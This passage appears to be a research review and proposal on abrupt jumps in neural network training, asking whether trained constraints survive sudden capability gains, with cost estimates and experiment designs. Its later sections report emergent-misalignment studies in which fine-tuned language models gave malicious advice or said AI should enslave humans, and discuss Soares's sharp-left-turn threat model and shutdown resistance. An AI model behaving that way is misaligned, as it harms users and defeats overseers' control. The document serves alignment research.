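| Prefix sum | The running total after each number | The correct first answer |
| Addition | The sum of two numbers of up to four digits | The correct leading digit, which is 0 or 1 |
| Permutation | The input tokens in a specified new order | The right tokens in the wrong order |
| Histogram | How often each number appears in the input | Almost complete repetition |
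| Reversal | The input backwards | Repetition, during a short plateau |
| Copying | The input unchanged | Repetition, during a very short plateau |

The partial solutions differ between tasks, so a researcher has to work out what a network can already do on each one. The pattern on the moving-window sum also appeared with up to six layers, several heads, different widths, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. In the deeper networks, the hidden states were less similar in the early layers and nearly parallel by the last layer.

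Baherwani and colleagues repeated the attention intervention on two different tasks, this time with softmax. In the first, each output bit is the parity of a fixed set of input bits, so the network must learn many sparse parities at once. With 16 input bits and three relevant bits per output, the loss fell in a series of jumps. They examined one jump closely and found that two heads had together learned which bits mattered for a single output. When the researchers added a constant to the attention scores on the relevant bits, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant bits per output, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the added constant and learned the task in under 1,000 with it.

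The second task was to predict a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Longer rows made the plateau longer, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps whatever the length of the row. Without this bias, an experimenter can lengthen the plateau by adding cells, although longer rows also take more compute to process.

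### Early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu then looked for the same signs in language models. They gave 100 school science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and had each model generate eight tokens per question. Before training, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of those tokens was between 0.4 and 0.65. It rose above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many answers were a single token repeated, such as a line break. The 7-billion-parameter model in OLMo-2, another open model family, had a similarity of about 0.93 at step 150, its earliest available checkpoint, and about 0.43 at step 600.

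Repetition and parallel hidden states therefore occur early in language model training, but Gopalani and Hu did not test whether slow attention learning causes them there. They could not calculate the attention progress measure, because ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, and they did not alter attention while a language model was training. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints after training. This showed that better patterns could supply a missing ability, but it did not show that they would have shortened a plateau.

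It is also unclear whether there was a plateau to shorten. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied how many directions the hidden states of Pythia and OLMo-2 models use across different texts. The number fell sharply at the start of training and later grew again, while the loss declined almost steadily, so a collapse in a language model's hidden states is not a reliable sign that the loss is about to drop suddenly. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model still produced repetitive text at step 1,000, well after the point in training where Gopalani and Hu found that its hidden states had moved apart, although the two studies used different prompts.

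Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, report a more sudden change inside the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. For each layer, they measured how clearly the hidden states distinguish one document from another and how many directions the states vary in within a document. In trained models, both measures settle into a narrow range in the deeper layers. At step 256, almost none of this model's deeper hidden states were in that range, and at step 512 the great majority were. But Pythia has no saved checkpoints between those two steps, so the change could have been spread over all 256 steps, half of the training up to step 512.

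## How much of each jump is explained and what a run costs

Researchers understand the jumps in small networks far better than anything similar in Pythia or OLMo, but they understand some of these networks much better than others. The table below compares the three possible host networks with grokked modular addition and induction heads. The last column shows roughly how many arithmetic operations one training run takes.

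| Network | Proved, with assumptions | Shown only by experiment | Unknown | What moves the jump | Progress measure | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear | Time and shape of every jump, for whitened inputs and small, balanced, aligned weights | The whole path from saddle to saddle from random weights | A proof of that path beyond the first escape | Starting weights, depth, singular values | Mode strength | 7 × 10⁷ |
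| Sparse parity | Learning with ±1 starting weights and huge batches; a plateau in accuracy for the disjoint-PolyNet | Jumps with ordinary weights and small batches | A proof of the plateau in ReLU networks; a formula for its length | n, k, starting weights, wrong answers | Relevant weights, Fourier gap, largest weight movement | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Matrix completion | Nothing | Copying before the jump, use of attention after it | The final algorithm; why attention learns slowly; variation between seeds | Number of layers, rank | None tested as a warning | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
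| Grokked modular addition | Results for simplified networks | The final mechanism forms while test accuracy is poor | A formula for the delay | Size of training set, weight decay | Strength of the frequencies the network uses | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Induction heads | Results for simplified transformers | The heads form as learning from context improves | How much other circuits contribute | Data, design of the attention layers | Attention to the word after an earlier match | 10¹⁸ |

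### Four levels of understanding

A researcher might be able to predict when a jump will come, explain why it is sudden, describe what the network computes afterwards, or control when the jump happens. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, Gopalani and colleagues point out that shortening a plateau by changing the softmax step in attention would not explain why the loss drops so sharply when the plateau ends.

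| Network | Predict the time | Explain the suddenness | Describe the final computation | Move the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Sparse parity | Partial | Partial | Good | Good |
| Matrix completion | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial |
| Grokked modular addition | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial |
| Induction heads | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial |

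Only the deep linear network has a formula that predicts, before training starts, when the jump will happen. For sparse parity, the best forecast comes from a trial run, because networks with the same starting weights jump at nearly the same step. Past runs also give a rough forecast for modular addition and induction heads. Matrix completion gets the lowest rating because nobody has published how much the jump time varies between runs.

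The jumps are fully explained in deep linear networks, where a mode grows faster the stronger it already is. Barak and colleagues proved something similar for the disjoint-PolyNet, but their account of ordinary ReLU networks rests on experiments and an analysis of the first gradient step. In modular addition, the network gradually builds a mechanism that replaces its memorised answers. An induction head is of little use until an earlier head supplies the information it needs. Both explanations are plausible, but neither predicts the shape of the loss curve. For matrix completion, the evidence suggests that attention is the slow part, but doesn't show why.

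The final computation is easiest to describe in a linear network, where the product of the weight matrices gives the function. In a parity network, the large weights show which input entries are relevant, but it is less clear how the neurons combine them. Nanda et al. described the mechanism behind modular addition in detail, and Olsson et al. did the same for induction heads.

For matrix completion, Gopalani and colleagues leave a mathematical description of the algorithm to future work. When they flattened five heads whose average attention patterns made no obvious sense, the error on hidden entries rose only from 0.0143 to 0.0158, so the more puzzling parts of the network may not matter much.

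An experimenter can move the jump in a linear network by a calculated amount. The jump in a parity network can also be moved, but measuring the shift takes a few trial runs. In matrix completion, adding layers makes the jump happen earlier only up to a point, and changing the rank changes the task. Gopalani and Hu triggered a jump partway through training by strengthening attention to the correct positions, but their method requires a known correct pattern, which the matrix-completion network does not yet have.

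### Progress measures as warnings

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure broadly, as anything computed from the state of training that helps to predict how much time is left. They point out that even a program checking possible answers in a fixed order has one, the number of steps so far. Only memoryless processes have no progress measure, because their current state doesn't help to predict the remaining time. The noise-driven escapes that Ersoy and Wiesner studied are nearly memoryless.

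A useful warning must come early enough to act on, stand out from ordinary noise, and use only information the researcher has.

| Measure | What the researcher must know | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mode strength | The target's directions | Throughout the plateau |
| Gradient noise along a mode | The target's directions | Rises in the plateau, peaks during the jump |
| Attention progress | The best attention pattern | Before the loss falls |
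| Fourier gap | The relevant entries | Present at the first step, can grow later |
| Separation of the activations by answer | The correct answers | Gradually, sometimes mostly after the jump starts |
| Largest weight movement | Nothing beyond the training data | Stands out once drift exceeds noise |
| Repetition and similar hidden states | Nothing | Both decline before the loss falls |

Every training run produces gradient noise, but Corlouer and colleagues measured it along the target's own directions, which requires knowing the target. Adding up the noise over all the weights would avoid this. However, in a two-layer linear network with one mode and correct training answers, their assumptions make the total proportional to w(s − w)², where w is the mode's strength and s its final value. The squared length of the average gradient is proportional to the same expression, so the total noise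 provides no additional information.

The gradient can give a good forecast. In the two-layer example with singular values 3 and 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the gradient's squared length is 0.112 at t = 0.3 and 0.360 at t = 0.5, when the loss has fallen by only about 1%. A researcher who knows the network is linear, but not what its modes are, could reason as follows.

1. The squared length grows at a rate of ln(0.360/0.112)/0.2 ≈ 5.84. During the plateau this rate is about 2s, so s ≈ 2.92.
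2. The squared length is about 2ws², so w ≈ 0.021.
3. The logistic formula then puts half strength at 0.5 + ln(2.92/0.021 − 1)/5.84 ≈ 1.34.

The true time is 1.33. With very small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so a sufficiently precise loss curve would give the same forecast.

This works less well for sparse parity, where the average gradient is small compared with the noise. For the ReLU neuron with 101 inputs and k = 2, the average gradient on a relevant weight is about 0.04, while the noise with a batch of 32 examples is about 0.12. A researcher would have to average over many more examples to measure the gradient, and no formula converts it into the time of the jump.

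Measuring the Fourier gap exactly is even harder. Barak and colleagues computed it by averaging over every possible input, which for 15 entries means 32,768 inputs. With 40 entries there are about 1.1 trillion, as many as a network would see in 340,000 training runs of 3.2 million examples each. Estimating the gap from samples takes less computation, but comparing relevant entries with irrelevant ones still requires knowing which entries are relevant.

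Chou and colleagues use measures that require only the correct answers. They measure the separation of the activations. They also train a new final layer on the network's current activations and compare its accuracy with the network's. If the new layer does better, the network already contains useful information that its own final layer isn't using. They call these measures diagnostic because the aim is to find which part of the network limits its performance. Their tests used finite training sets, and the accuracy gap may be much smaller in online training.

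### Networks whose task is not fully known

The developers of a large language model know what data they train it on, but they don't have a complete list of the abilities it might gain. They therefore can't use measures that depend on knowing the mechanism. Measures that depend on correct answers work only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

The remaining measures can show that something is changing, but not what the network is about to learn. They also become harder to interpret when a network is learning many things at once. The weight that has moved furthest probably belongs to an ability the network is already far along in learning, which could hide early progress on the next one. The length of the gradient has the same problem. The forecast above was accurate because one mode contributed almost all of the gradient.

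Host networks could still help test such warnings before anyone relies on them in a larger model. One researcher would choose the task, and another would try to forecast the jump without knowing the relevant entries or modes. Some runs should use random answers, as Barak and colleagues did when measuring weight movement, so that there is nothing to learn and any forecast of a jump is a false alarm.

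### The arithmetic of one run

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × examples, or 6 × weights × tokens for a transformer. For each example, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the network computes its answer. Calculating the gradients takes about four more operations per weight, which brings the total to six.

A parity network with 40 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has 40,000 weights in its first layer. The biases and output weights add about 2,000. With batches of 32, it sees 3.2 million examples in 100,000 steps, so a run takes

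6 × 42,000 × 3,200,000 ≈ 8 × 10¹¹ operations.

The matrix-completion run trains for 50,000 steps, with 256 matrices per step and 49 tokens per matrix, or about 6.3 × 10⁸ tokens in total. Gopalani and colleagues don't state the number of weights or the width of their main network, though they tested widths from 64 to 1,024. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² weights, so four layers have about 3.1 million at width 256 and 28 million at width 768. A run then takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations at width 256 and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ at width 768.

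This leaves out the comparisons between positions in the attention layers, but for a 7 × 7 matrix they add about 3% at width 256 and 1% at width 768. Larger matrices take more compute mainly because they contain more tokens and need deeper networks. Gopalani and colleagues used 12 layers for 15 × 15 matrices, which takes about 14 times as much compute as the main run at the same width and number of steps.

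A linear network with four 12 × 12 layers has 576 weights. If it trains on one example at a time for 20,000 steps, a run takes about 7 × 10⁷ operations, and a thousand such runs need less arithmetic than one parity run.

The formula replaces most runs done only to find when a jump happens, since evaluating it takes a few operations per mode. An alignment experiment still needs its runs if the trained constraint disturbs the aligned weights that the formula assumes.

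### The price of 1,000 seeds

Researchers need to repeat a run with many random seeds, which change the starting weights and training examples. The prices below assume that a graphics processor (GPU) costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 10¹³ operations per second in practice, and they would double at half that speed.

| Network | Weights | Examples or tokens per run | Price of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
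| Deep linear, four layers | 576 | 20,000 | Far below one cent |
| Sparse parity | 42,000 | 3.2 million | $0.04 |
| Grokked modular addition | 200,000 | 460 million | $30 |
| Matrix completion, width 256 | 3.1 million | 630 million | $660 |
| Matrix completion, width 768 | 28 million | 630 million | $5,900 |
| Induction heads | 43 million | 5 billion | $72,000 |

The modular addition figures are for a one-layer transformer of width 128, trained for 40,000 passes over 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The induction head figures are for a model with two attention layers of width 768 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trained on ordinary text. Training on artificial sequences with a small vocabulary would take much less compute.

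The prices for the smallest networks are too low, because a GPU spends most of its time starting each step instead of calculating. If every step takes a millisecond, a parity run lasts 100 seconds, and 1,000 runs in a row take 28 hours and cost about $56. Training many networks at once on the same GPU would remove much of the extra cost.

Stopping matrix completion runs at step 20,000 would cut their cost by 60%. The jump comes near step 15,000, so this would still leave 5,000 steps for measurements after it. This assumes the jump comes at a similar time for every seed, which a small pilot study would have to confirm.

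A full study also needs more than one set of runs. Testing five strengths of constraint at three network sizes, with a gradual control for each combination, would take 30 conditions. With 1,000 seeds per condition, the parity study would cost about $1,700 even if the networks trained one after another. The matrix-completion study at width 768 would cost nearly $180,000.

About 400 runs per condition are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a constraint survival rate of 50% and one of 60%, so most comparisons don't need 1,000 seeds.

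### Costs that compute leaves out

The experimenter first has to tune the learning rate. Barak and colleagues tried four rates with 25 runs at each, so repeating their procedure for one setting takes 100 runs. These cost almost nothing for parity and about $590 for matrix completion at width 768. Adding a trained constraint could change which learning rate works best, which would require tuning again.

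Some runs will also fail. If only one in five learns the task, the minimum Barak and colleagues required, 1,000 successful runs will take about 5,000 attempts. In some comparisons, they reported the time taken by the fastest tenth of runs, because unlucky starting weights made other runs very slow. A budget based on those times would be too small. Discarding failed runs could also bias the results, since the starting weights might affect both whether the network learns the task and whether the constraint survives.

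Analysing the trained networks can take more work than training them. A computer can calculate the strength of every mode in a linear network almost instantly. Merrill and colleagues' neuron-removal test needs no human judgement, but running it on a parity network with 1,000 neurons and 8,192 test strings takes about 7 × 10¹¹ operations, nearly as many as training.

The analysis of matrix completion relied on people inspecting attention patterns to decide what the heads were doing. Which head does which job will probably vary with the seed, so somebody would have to repeat this work for each network or automate it. At one hour per network and $50 an hour, analysing 1,000 networks by hand would cost $50,000, more than eight times as much as training them at width 768.

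A researcher who wants to study a transformer could avoid most of these costs by starting with the moving-window sum that Gopalani and Hu used. Each sequence has 33 tokens, and the network learns the task within a few hundred steps. At 500 steps and an assumed width of 256, a run takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations, so 1,000 runs cost about $1. The correct attention pattern is also known in advance, so a program can check every trained network.

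## Testing whether a trained constraint survives a jump

No published experiment appears to have trained a small network to follow a constraint and tested whether the constraint survives a jump, although a brief literature search could have missed one. The closest work is an experiment on shortcuts in parity networks and several studies of language models that start to misbehave during fine-tuning. Neither shows whether a trained constraint survives a jump, but both are useful for designing an experiment that would.

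### A shortcut that stays in the network

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained a two-layer ReLU network to learn two parities from fresh examples. In one of their main settings, the correct answer was always the parity of ten input bits. The parity of four other bits served as a shortcut because it matched the correct answer on a fraction λ of the examples. The network learned the shortcut first and the ten-bit parity later, since parities of fewer bits are much easier to learn.

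The shortcut slowed learning of the harder parity. Qiu and colleagues calculate that once a network relies on the shortcut, the gradient towards the correct parity is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 when λ = 0.9.

The network eventually used the correct parity to answer, but the shortcut did not always disappear. The researchers tested for it by retraining only the final layer to output the shortcut. This still worked after long training when λ was high, but when λ was about 0.6, it worked less and less well as the network learned the correct parity.

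Their loss function helps explain the difference. If the network already gives a strong output for the correct parity, the loss is lowest when the shortcut contributes ½ ln(λ/(1 − λ)) to the output. This is 1.10 for λ = 0.9 but only 0.20 for λ = 0.6, so minimizing the loss favors keeping a reliable shortcut much more than a poor one.

A shortcut differs from a trained constraint in that it gives the wrong answer on some training examples, so training pushes the network to stop relying on it. Still, the result shows that a network can stop relying on a rule for its answers but still encode it. An experiment on constraints should therefore record both the network's answers and what a retrained final layer can recover.

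### Abrupt misalignment in fine-tuned language models

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated questions, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it more reliably by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers to general questions up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent.

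They also produced it with a very small change to the model. They froze a model with 14 billion weights and trained a single rank-one adapter, which adds the product of two vectors to one weight matrix. With this adapter, 9.5% to 21.5% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the training data.

According to Truong's (2026) summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, the adapter took only a narrow window of training steps to learn the direction that causes misalignment, and the transition was visible in both the weights and the behaviour. Truong also describes a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, who found that the behaviour changed well after the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) had peaked. If a trained constraint behaves the same way, a researcher who stops measuring when the gradient settles down could miss the constraint's failure.

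Later work casts doubt on how general the transition is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment, but the adapter's sharpest change of direction, near step 200, did not match the change in behaviour. One weakness of this comparison is that the change of direction comes from a run with one adapter, while the misalignment scores are labelled as coming from a run with adapters throughout the model.

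Rao and colleagues' other finding, which matters more for experimental design, was that an apparently robust constraint had depended on an irrelevant feature of the data. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

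Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a smaller model every two steps during fine-tuning. With bad medical data, malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, 3–4% of the way through training. There was no long plateau beforehand, so this would not count as a jump as the term is used for parity or linear networks. Made-up facts increased from step 2, and Park and colleagues propose using this increase as an early warning. They say it gives 18 to 22 checkpoints of warning, but the onset times they report are about seven checkpoints apart.

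All of these are changes in misbehaviour, not gains in capability. The models could already write fluent advice, good or bad, and the training data rewarded them for giving bad advice. The sharp left turn is a different worry, that good behaviour will fail because a system has become more capable, even though nobody trained it to misbehave. Fine-tuning studies show that a constraint can fail quickly under training that rewards breaking it, but they don't show what happens when the network learns something new without such training.

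*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) measured capability in models trained to prefer one answer over another. In one model, scores on three logic questions turned positive only in a narrow range of training strengths. This sharp change is between separate training runs, so it does not show how a capability changes during a single run. The result also concerns how alignment training affects capability, whereas the sharp left turn concerns how a gain in capability affects alignment.

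The three designs that follow are proposals for filling this gap, one for each host network.

### Proposal for a linear network: shared hidden directions

In a two-layer linear network that meets the assumptions of the exact solution, each mode follows dw/dt = 2(s − w)w independently of the other modes. Suppose the network has already learned a constraint as one mode, to strength c, and now learns a capability through other modes. The new training data alone determine how the constraint changes.

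- If the target still includes the constraint, then w = s and the constraint stays where it is.
- If the target no longer includes it, the data call for zero output along that mode, so s = 0 and dw/dt = −2w². The solution is w = c/(1 + 2ct). For c = 1, the constraint has fallen to 0.27 by t = 1.33, when a capability with singular value 3 that started at strength 0.001 is halfway through its jump. It would have fallen just as far without the capability.
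- If the new inputs never point in the constraint's input direction, the constraint receives no gradient and stays at c.

The jump cannot break the constraint in any of these cases, so running the experiment would reveal nothing. The assumptions have to be relaxed.

*Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, by Braun, Dominé and colleagues, points out that most real cases violate the assumption that modes are independent. It extends the exact solution to networks that start with prior knowledge, in which one mode's input can produce another mode's output. An experimenter can create this interference by making the constraint and the capability share part of the hidden layer.

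For example, suppose the constraint has strength 1 and its hidden direction is at 45 degrees to the capability's initial hidden direction. The capability has singular value 3 and starting strength 0.001, and its training inputs never include the constraint's input. Solving the gradient descent equations numerically for very small steps gives the following results. The last two columns describe the network's response to the constraint's input, which should be 1 in the constraint's output direction and 0 in the capability's.

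| Time | Strength of capability | Output in the constraint's direction | Output in the capability's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 1.45 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 2.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| End | 3.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The network still produces most of the output the constraint requires, but it adds an equally large output that the constraint forbids. Most of this damage happens during the jump. It occurs because the second layer learns to respond to the capability's hidden direction, which the constraint's input partly activates.

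In this network, a longer plateau, with a later and more sharply separated jump, would damage the constraint less. If the capability's signal passes through the constraint's hidden direction, it triggers the constraint's output at the wrong time, and training corrects this error. The shared part of the signal therefore grows more slowly during the plateau, at a rate of 2.54 compared with 3 for the rest. A starting strength a thousand times smaller would lengthen the plateau, and the unwanted output would end at roughly 0.5 instead of 0.85.

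Random directions in a wide hidden layer are almost perpendicular, so the experimenter would need a narrow layer or deliberately chosen starting weights to get substantial overlap. The experimenter could then vary the overlap and use perpendicular directions, which should cause no damage, as a check.

### Proposal for a parity network: a flag in two contexts

For sparse parity, the experimenter adds two bits to the input, a flag and a marker for context A or B. In both contexts, the correct answer is the parity of the k relevant entries when the flag is off and +1 when it is on. The training data include flagged examples only from context A, and the test uses flagged examples from context B.

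The training data do not determine what the network should do in that test. It could learn that the flag always requires +1, or that the flag matters only in context A. Both rules fit every training example, so the training loss does not directly favor removing the general rule when the network learns the parity.

Before the jump, the experimenter has to confirm that the network answers +1 to flagged strings in context B. Its answers to unflagged strings should average about zero, because a network biased towards +1 on all strings would also pass the first check. The experimenter should repeat the test after the jump, counting only flagged strings whose parity is −1, because a network that had learned parity but ignored the flag would still answer +1 to the others.

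The constraint can fail in a simple way. Suppose the network's output is the sum of a flag contribution and a parity contribution, and training uses the hinge loss. Before the jump, a flag contribution of 1 is enough to bring the loss on flagged examples to zero. After the jump, the parity contributes +1 or −1, so the flag has to contribute 2 in context A to keep the loss at zero when the parity is −1. If the flag's contribution grows only in context A, it is still 1 in context B. A flagged string in context B with parity −1 then gets an output of 1 − 1 = 0, and the network no longer obeys the rule, even though its training loss is zero.

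Only an experiment can show whether the increase carries over to context B. Recording the size of the output as well as its sign would reveal if the rule is weakening before it fails.

Flagged examples contain no information about the parity, so they delay the jump. If they make up 10% of the data, the average gradient towards the parity falls by 10%, and the network needs about 23% more examples to distinguish it from noise. Any pilot run for timing the jump should therefore include the constraint.

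The experimenter could also stop showing flagged examples shortly before the jump. This would test whether the rule persists without further training on it, but if the rule failed, ordinary forgetting would be a more likely explanation.

### Proposal for matrix completion: withholding visible entries

Requiring the transformer to output zero for hidden entries whenever a warning is present would be a poor test. Before its jump, the network can only copy, so it outputs zero for all hidden entries and would follow the rule perfectly without having learned it. If it then output other values despite the warning after the jump, the experimenter might wrongly report that a learned constraint had broken.

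The rule should instead concern visible entries, which the network can already copy during the plateau. For instance, the experimenter could mark some visible entries as withheld and require the network to output zero for them. A network that copies these entries anyway has an average squared error of about 0.222 on them, while one that follows the rule has an error near zero. Violations are therefore possible and easy to detect both before and after the jump.

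As in the parity design, the training data would include withheld entries in context A only, and the test would use them in context B. The experimenter should add the withholding mark and the context to the embedding of each entry. If they were separate tokens at the start of the sequence, the network would need attention to read them, and attention learns slowly. The network might then learn the rule and the capability in the same jump, so there would be no learned rule to test before it.

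### Controls

Three comparisons are needed to tell damage from the jump apart from other causes.

**The same task without a plateau.** For linear networks, large starting weights are a promising control. Braun and colleagues found that networks with large starting weights learned quickly, with no steps in the loss. If the two layers were also balanced, these networks ended with the same internal similarities between inputs as networks with small starting weights. For parity, wide networks with kth-power neurons can learn without a plateau. Matrix completion has no good equivalent. Starting with trained attention layers might remove the plateau, but the network would then have part of the capability before it learned the constraint.

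The experimenter should compare runs at the same level of capability, because after the same number of steps, one run would be far ahead of the other.

**The constraint without the capability.** In these runs, the network trains for just as long on data from which it cannot learn the capability. Parity examples would have random answers when the flag is off. The transformer would receive matrices of unrelated random numbers, which it can copy but not complete. If the constraint also fades, the capability did not cause the fading. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives exact solutions in which training on later tasks overwrites earlier knowledge, so this test matters even in linear networks.

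The models being compared must be trained for the same number of steps. Pollanen found that a model trained for 200 steps at a high strength and then 200 at a lower one scored worse on logic than a model trained for only 200 steps at the lower strength, and concluded that the early exposure caused lasting damage. However, the first model had also trained for twice as long, which could explain its lower score. Ruling this out would have required a run of 400 steps at the lower strength.

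Experimenters should train networks from many random seeds and publish the result for each one, because a 50% average could mean that every network obeys the rule in half the test cases or that half the networks obey it in all of them. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), each training run either fully succeeded or fully failed at inferring rules missing from the training data. If constraints behave like this, experimenters need the individual results to study what distinguishes the networks that keep the rule. They should also decide in advance what counts as survival, such as obeying the rule on 95% of test cases.

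### Results for and against the sharp left turn

The controls give each outcome a different meaning.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The constraint fails in runs with a jump and survives gradual learning of the same task | Sudden learning itself does damage; the clearest support for the worry |
| It fails equally often in both | Gaining the capability does damage, however gradually it happens |
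| It also fails when there is no capability to learn | Ordinary forgetting |
| It weakens steadily during the plateau | Hidden progress does the damage, and the jump only reveals it |
| It stops controlling the answers, but a retrained final layer can recover it | The network has kept the information and no longer acts on it |
| It survives in nearly all runs, with several strengths and sizes | Evidence against the narrow claim, for that kind of network and rule |

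If sudden and gradual runs damage the constraint equally, the result would still support part of Soares's argument, because the core of the threat model does not require a discrete transition. It would mean that developers should worry about the capability gain itself, and that slowing that gain within a training run would not help.

If the constraint can still be recovered from the network but the network no longer follows it, that outcome would be the closest match to Soares's picture of a system that understands what people want and does something else. Retraining the final layer might then be enough to restore the rule.

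The linear example predicts damage to the constraint whenever hidden directions overlap, and less damage after a longer plateau. If parity networks and transformers showed the same pattern, the evidence would favour ordinary interference between tasks over a special effect of sudden learning.

### Networks without goals

The main objection to all three proposals is that these networks have no goals and no knowledge of their situation. Soares's argument about shutdown applies only to systems with goals, and a parity network has nothing to gain from ignoring a flag. It also cannot recognise that it is in training or work out that a rule is an obstacle. If its constraint survives, a defender of the sharp left turn can fairly reply that the network lacked the properties that make the turn dangerous.

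The threat model also includes a failure that does not require goals, in which new abilities come from a mechanism that alignment training never affected. The flag example shows how this could happen. There, a rule strong enough to control a weak network is too weak to control the mechanism that develops later, and the training loss does not reveal the problem. Experiments on small networks can show how often this happens and which ways of teaching a rule prevent it.

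This answer is stronger if constraints break than if they survive. If they often broke in networks with no goals, developers would have a problem to solve before considering goals. If they nearly always survived, the experiments would rule out only one route to failure and leave untested the one that worries Soares most.

Small language models could narrow the gap. Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, so models of that size already have general patterns of good and bad behaviour that training can change. A researcher could teach one of them a rule and then train it on a task that it learns suddenly, using data with no harmful examples. The model would still be far from the system that Soares describes, but its constraint, unlike a flag bit, would be part of how it treats people.
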